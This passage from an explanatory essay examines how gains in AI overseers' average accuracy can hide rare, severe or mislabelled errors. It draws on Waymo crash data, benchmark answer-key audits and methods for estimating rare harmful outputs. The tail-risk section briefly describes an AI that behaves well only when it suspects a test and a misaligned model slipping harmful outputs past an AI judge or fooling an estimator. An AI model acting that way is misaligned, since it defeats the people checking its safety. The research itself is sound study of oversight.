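| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The most severe crashes fell the most. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Independent researchers found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

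The mix of crashes also changed. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up about half of the total. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and in many of the rear-end crashes another driver probably hit the Waymo. Such crashes are hard for a careful driver to prevent, but most aren't very severe, so the remaining errors became harder to prevent without becoming more serious.

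Three serious crashes is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is probably at least 85%. The record provides much less evidence about the very worst crashes. Koopman suggested that if a critical accident happens once in 100 million miles, a developer needs about a billion miles of testing, nearly four times what Waymo had driven.

None of this refutes the heavy-tail argument, because Waymo compares its cars with people. People have serious crashes for fairly ordinary reasons, such as being drunk, drowsy or distracted, and a computer avoids all of those. Koopman's argument is about what happens as the same computer improves. Testing it would require comparing serious crashes under Waymo's current software with those under its earlier software, and there have been far too few to compare.

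Events on freeways in 2026 fit Koopman's view better. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. The state called the cars an imminent hazard, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year. According to Fortune, Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

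So these errors don't appear in the crash figures, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways anyway. They could still have been very severe, since a car entering a freeway construction zone may encounter workers on foot. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns against treating a dangerous event as harmless because nobody got hurt. A record of actual harm is a poor guide to severity when the most dangerous errors are rare and, by luck, usually harm no one.

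Koopman counts a situation as an edge case if a car's training data contain too little of it, however ordinary it seems to people, so even common road works can be one. By that definition, a developer creates new edge cases by sending the car somewhere new. Aguilar Prieto (2026) writes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo's cars could use freeways in only five of its 13 areas. Moving from city streets to freeways is like giving an AI harder and riskier work after it has done well on easier tasks, and a good average on the easier tasks doesn't show that it is ready for the harder ones.

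Finding an error doesn't guarantee a fix. Koopman cites a Wired report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

All of this concerns improvements to the driver rather than to oversight of the driver. The closest equivalent to an overseer is the remote assistant, a person the car can ask for help when it is unsure. Koopman thinks robotaxis need remote assistants, but the car has to recognise that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If the car does ask, the assistant has to understand a confusing scene quickly and may get it wrong. Sending a person only the answers an AI is unsure about has the same weakness.

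### Where the fields agree and conflict

In software and driving, improvement removed the common failures first and left ones that were rarer or harder to prevent. Breast cancer screening fits this pattern less well, since AI helped about as much in dense breasts as elsewhere. In all three fields, the worst errors were too few to measure well. There were 175 interval cancers among 106,000 women and three serious crashes in 271 million miles.

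Findings on the severity of the remaining errors conflict across fields. The cancers that screening misses are worse than those it finds, but AI support doesn't seem to have widened the gap. Waymo's remaining crashes on city streets are less severe than human drivers', while its freeway errors could have caused much more harm than its crash record suggests. Adams's data don't cover severity, and nobody has the figures for clinical diagnosis.

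Part of the difference probably comes from how people choose what to fix. People who wait for failures notice the frequent faults, regardless of how much harm those faults do. Road-safety engineers concentrate on crashes that injure people, and a developer could spend most of its review time on the AI errors that would do the most harm. But engineers can tell which crashes were serious because someone got hurt, and doctors eventually diagnose many of the cancers they missed. Flawed research on AI safety may produce no such evidence in time.

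## How to read a gain in average accuracy

Most oversight papers lead with a single comparison, such as judges being right 70% of the time without a new method and 78% with it. That gain could come from removing the worst errors or only the mildest ones. To find out which, a reader can check which tasks the researchers sampled, how the gain varies with difficulty, how much harm the remaining errors do, how many cases each figure rests on, and whether the answer key is right. Few papers do well on all five, partly because each check takes money or expert time.

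### Which tasks the test leaves out

Tests need known answers, so 95% accuracy covers only work that somebody can already check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for work that nobody can check yet. One is a form of sandwiching, which uses tasks that experts can judge but the non-experts in the test can't. The other is research that scientists finished after the model's training data cutoff. Researchers might give an AI agent the notes and code from partway through such a project, then compare its conclusions with what the scientists eventually found.

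Tests with non-experts show whether a method can make up for knowledge that the overseer lacks but experts have. They can't reveal mistakes that all the experts make, because the experts supply the answer key. If a whole field shares a false assumption, an overseer who spots it is marked wrong.

Recent research partly avoids this, since an experiment can surprise the experts. But scientists tend to publish projects that reached a clear answer, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about questions that may never get one. Each new model is also trained on more recent data, so there are fewer results left to test it on. More results can be used to test older models, but those models are weaker than the ones people most need to oversee.

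Even on tasks with known answers, a correct verdict can be luck. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments check whether a judge rejects a flawed solution, not whether the judge found the flaw. Suppose a judge rejects 60 of 100 flawed proofs but identifies the real mistake in only 35. The other 25 rejections came from general suspicion or from objections to correct steps, and might disappear if the proofs were better written. *FindTheFlaws* provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Such notes are expensive, so few datasets have them.

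### Sorting the results by difficulty

Results split by difficulty are more useful than an average, unless the researchers defined the hard items as those an overseer got wrong. Suppose 1,000 items are equally difficult. The old overseer has an 80% chance of judging each item correctly, and the new one has an independent 85% chance. The table shows what happens if researchers sort the items by either overseer's mistakes.

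| Group of items | Number | Old overseer's accuracy | New overseer's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old overseer wrong ("hard") | 200 | 0% | 85% |
| Old overseer right ("easy") | 800 | 100% | 85% |
| New overseer wrong ("hard") | 150 | 80% | 0% |
| New overseer right ("easy") | 850 | 80% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the new overseer seems to have improved greatly on hard items and become slightly worse on easy ones. In the last two, it seems to have become useless on hard items. Both patterns come entirely from the sorting. A milder version of this effect can occur when developers build a "hard" test from questions that one model failed and then report that another model does better on it.

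Researchers can avoid this by measuring difficulty some other way, such as by how long experts needed, how often a separate group of people got each item right, or how many other AI judges got it wrong. But an item that is hard for others may be easy for the overseer being tested. Researchers can also have the overseer judge every item several times, then use half of the verdicts to sort the items by difficulty and the other half to measure accuracy. Good or bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. This takes little effort with an AI overseer, but people remember items they have seen, so an experiment with human overseers would need several similar people for each item.

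### Weighing errors by the harm they do

When a few outcomes cause most of the harm, the mean doesn't summarise what matters, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues. The most direct remedy is to report expected harm, based on blind severity ratings by experts, alongside the number of errors.

Experts may disagree about the severity ratings, and the result will depend heavily on a few cases. Suppose that of 100 errors in a test, 95 cause 1 unit of harm each and five cause 100 units each. By a standard formula for weighted averages, these 100 errors give about as much statistical information as seven equally weighted ones. A paper should therefore also report the raw counts at each severity level and the uncertainty in the total. *Epistemic Norms* notes that nuclear regulators already expect an explicit analysis of uncertainty instead of a single estimate of the remaining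 risk.

Some medical benchmarks look at the worst answer instead. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, with scoring criteria written by doctors. One of its measures is a worst-of-k score, which researchers calculate by having a model answer the same case several times:

> worst-of-k score = average, over all cases, of the lowest score among k answers to the same case

With k = 1, this is the ordinary average. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower.

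Other medical researchers have since used the measure. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which models answered each of 60 cases ten times. At k = 10, MedGPT, a model built for medicine, lost about a third of its score, and Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) applies the same method to 74 dental cases, again with ten answers per case.

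A worst-of-k score mostly measures how inconsistent a model is, not how severe its errors are. A model with a 90% chance of being safe each time it answers a case has a worst-of-10 score of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while a model that always fails on the same 10% of cases scores 90%, even though both average 90%. An overseer with a permanent blind spot would therefore do well on this measure. The measure also gives every case equal weight, so a dangerous mistake about a heart attack counts no more than one about a blister unless the scoring criteria reflect the difference. It is a useful addition to severity ratings for anyone who will run a model many times, but it can't replace them.

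### Whether there are enough hard cases

If an overseer gets 12 of 20 hard items wrong, the measured error rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Suppose a new method reduces the errors from 12 to eight, a fall of a third. Even if it corrected four verdicts and introduced no new errors, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight if the two methods were equally good.

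Researchers need roughly 100 hard items for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the error rate on those items from 60% to 40%. If one item in 20 is hard, the test needs about 2,000 items. Most oversight experiments are too small to show whether errors on the hardest items changed, so "no significant change on hard items" often means only that the test had too few hard items.

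Researchers can measure errors on hard items with a smaller test if they include extra hard items on purpose. A test of 500 hard and 500 easy items has ten times as many hard ones as a random sample of 1,000 in which 5% are hard. The researchers can still calculate the ordinary average by weighting the hard group's error rate at 5% and the easy group's at 95%. But they have to know in advance which items are hard, and people who see many hard items may check more carefully than they would in ordinary work.

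A test that finds no failures has to be large to show that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ n. So 300 clean cases rule out only failure rates above 1%, and it takes about 30,000 to rule out rates above one in 10,000. If one case fails, it takes about 47,000 cases.

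This calculation assumes the cases are independent and resemble the work the AI will actually do. Running 300 prompts 100 times each gives 30,000 results but little information about any other prompt. It also assumes someone notices every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the test needs 60,000 clean cases. Nobody knows the miss rate for failures that no checker can recognise, so no number of clean cases can rule those out.

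### Estimating failures too rare to find

Researchers can estimate how often some rare failures happen by making them more common and correcting for the change, a method called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing even one such failure.

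They also showed that a single try can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be far off for another with the same meaning. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on fairly small models.

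In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its developers can test. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a given harmful output, then took the ten highest probabilities and extended their trend to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the output, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a 0.2% chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 1.7% chance.

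When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, though a tenfold error could easily change whether a release is acceptable. The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but people looking for weaknesses will break that assumption. The researchers tested the method on increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of prompts, whereas a popular model may receive billions.

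Both methods require someone to find at least some prompts or outputs that point to the failure. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes an attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure instead. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, but if they tend to be active together, it could be as high as 1%.

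Estimating a model's probability of catastrophe could in principle expose an AI that behaves well only because it suspects a test. Such an AI would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested, so its estimate should be higher than an honest model's, even if no tester ever catches it. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to eventually train models until the estimate is acceptably low. That would require an estimator that the model can't learn to fool.

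The methods are still far from that. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several of them on tiny models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would produce a particular word or word fragment, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which also beat ordinary sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reported that a method without samples can beat sampling, but on simple, untrained networks.

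An estimator's failures can also be easy to misread. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs because it never finds an input that triggers them. Another method tended to overestimate, and it came out ahead when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer that method.

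All of this work assumes somebody can recognise a failure once it occurs. Angell and colleagues used an AI judge and warn that a capable misaligned model might get harmful outputs past it. The Alignment Research Center assumes a detector for catastrophic actions, which it says it doesn't yet know how to build. These methods can therefore help with rare but recognisable failures, such as instructions for making a poison gas, but not with a subtle error in a safety study that every judge would approve.

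### Whether the answer key is right

As an overseer improves, mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Suppose the key to a set of two-choice questions is wrong on 3% of them, and the overseer's own errors are unrelated to the key's.

| Overseer's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors caused by the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 87.6% | 22% |
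| 99% | 96.1% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 97% |

Between the second and third rows, the overseer eliminates 90% of its errors, but its measured accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, to just below 97%. Nearly all of the remaining measured errors come from mistakes in the answer key, though to a reader they would look like hard items that even the best overseers get wrong.

Faulty answer keys can also hide real errors. Once models score around 95% on a benchmark, researchers often blame the remaining errors on bad labels and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether this was justified. They took questions from 15 older benchmarks, inspected those that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

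Accounting for bad questions cut the average model's errors from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, which has slightly harder problems. On a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, errors fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. Bad questions therefore explained 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP but only 10% on the puzzles.

Many of the real errors were on questions that people find easy. In one puzzle, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most models thought "it" was the pen. When three of the models had to say which of two events happened second, they chose the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this rounding mistake much more often when the right answer was a prime number or close to one. These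 models are all from early 2025 or before, and newer ones do better. But the results show that the errors models still make when they score near the top of a benchmark can follow a pattern and can be on questions that are easy for people.

Vendrow and colleagues mostly didn't recheck questions on which every model agreed with the answer key, so they could have missed questions where the key and all the models were wrong. If researchers comparing two overseers recheck only the new one's apparent errors, every correction raises its score, and they never find the items where it matched a faulty key. Someone who can't see the key or the verdicts should judge all the items on which either overseer disagreed with the key, plus a random sample of the rest. This takes expert time, and experts make mistakes. When Vendrow and colleagues checked 100 questions that another group had already reviewed,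 they disagreed about one, where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### One table, read twice

In an example with invented figures, a company replaces its AI reviewer with a new one and tests both on checking invoices and code changes. People not otherwise involved in the test rate how hard each item is and how much harm a wrong verdict would do. All ten code changes rated severe for harm are also among those rated hard.

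| | Invoices | Wrong verdicts, old | Wrong verdicts, new | Code changes | Wrong verdicts, old | Wrong verdicts, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Routine | 1,500 | 90 | 45 | 1,980 | 188 | 88 |
| Hard | 500 | 110 | 55 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Severe if wrong | 400 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Judged by average accuracy, the new reviewer helps both jobs equally. It raises accuracy from 90% to 95% in each, which halves the errors.

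For code, the five checks lead to a different reading. The test used only faults that engineers had already found, so it can't show how either reviewer handles faults the engineers missed. The whole improvement came from routine changes, and the share of remaining errors that were on hard changes doubled from 6% to 12%. If a severe error does 100 times as much harm as any other, total harm fell by only 13%. However, the test included only 20 hard changes, so either reviewer's true error rate on them could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

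Then an expert rejudges all 20 hard changes without seeing the key, and finds the key wrong on seven. The new reviewer had judged all seven correctly, and the old one only three. With the key corrected, switching to the new reviewer cuts errors on hard changes from 13 to five, and severe errors from seven to three. Seven corrections in a test of 2,000 items have raised the estimated reduction in harm from 13% to 56%. The new reviewer probably helps with hard changes, but ten severe cases are too few to say how much harm it prevents. The company needs to test it on many more severe cases.

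A manager who read only the first row of the table would have judged the invoice results correctly. The invoices were a random sample from the past year, and the company learned the right answer to each when it settled its accounts. Errors fell by half on routine, hard and severe invoices alike. Both reviewers got severe invoices wrong no more often than the rest, so harm also fell by half, whatever weight severe errors are given. With 400 severe invoices, the fall in severe errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 16% to 70%. Rechecking the answer key changed almost nothing, and no invoice was large enough to threaten the company.
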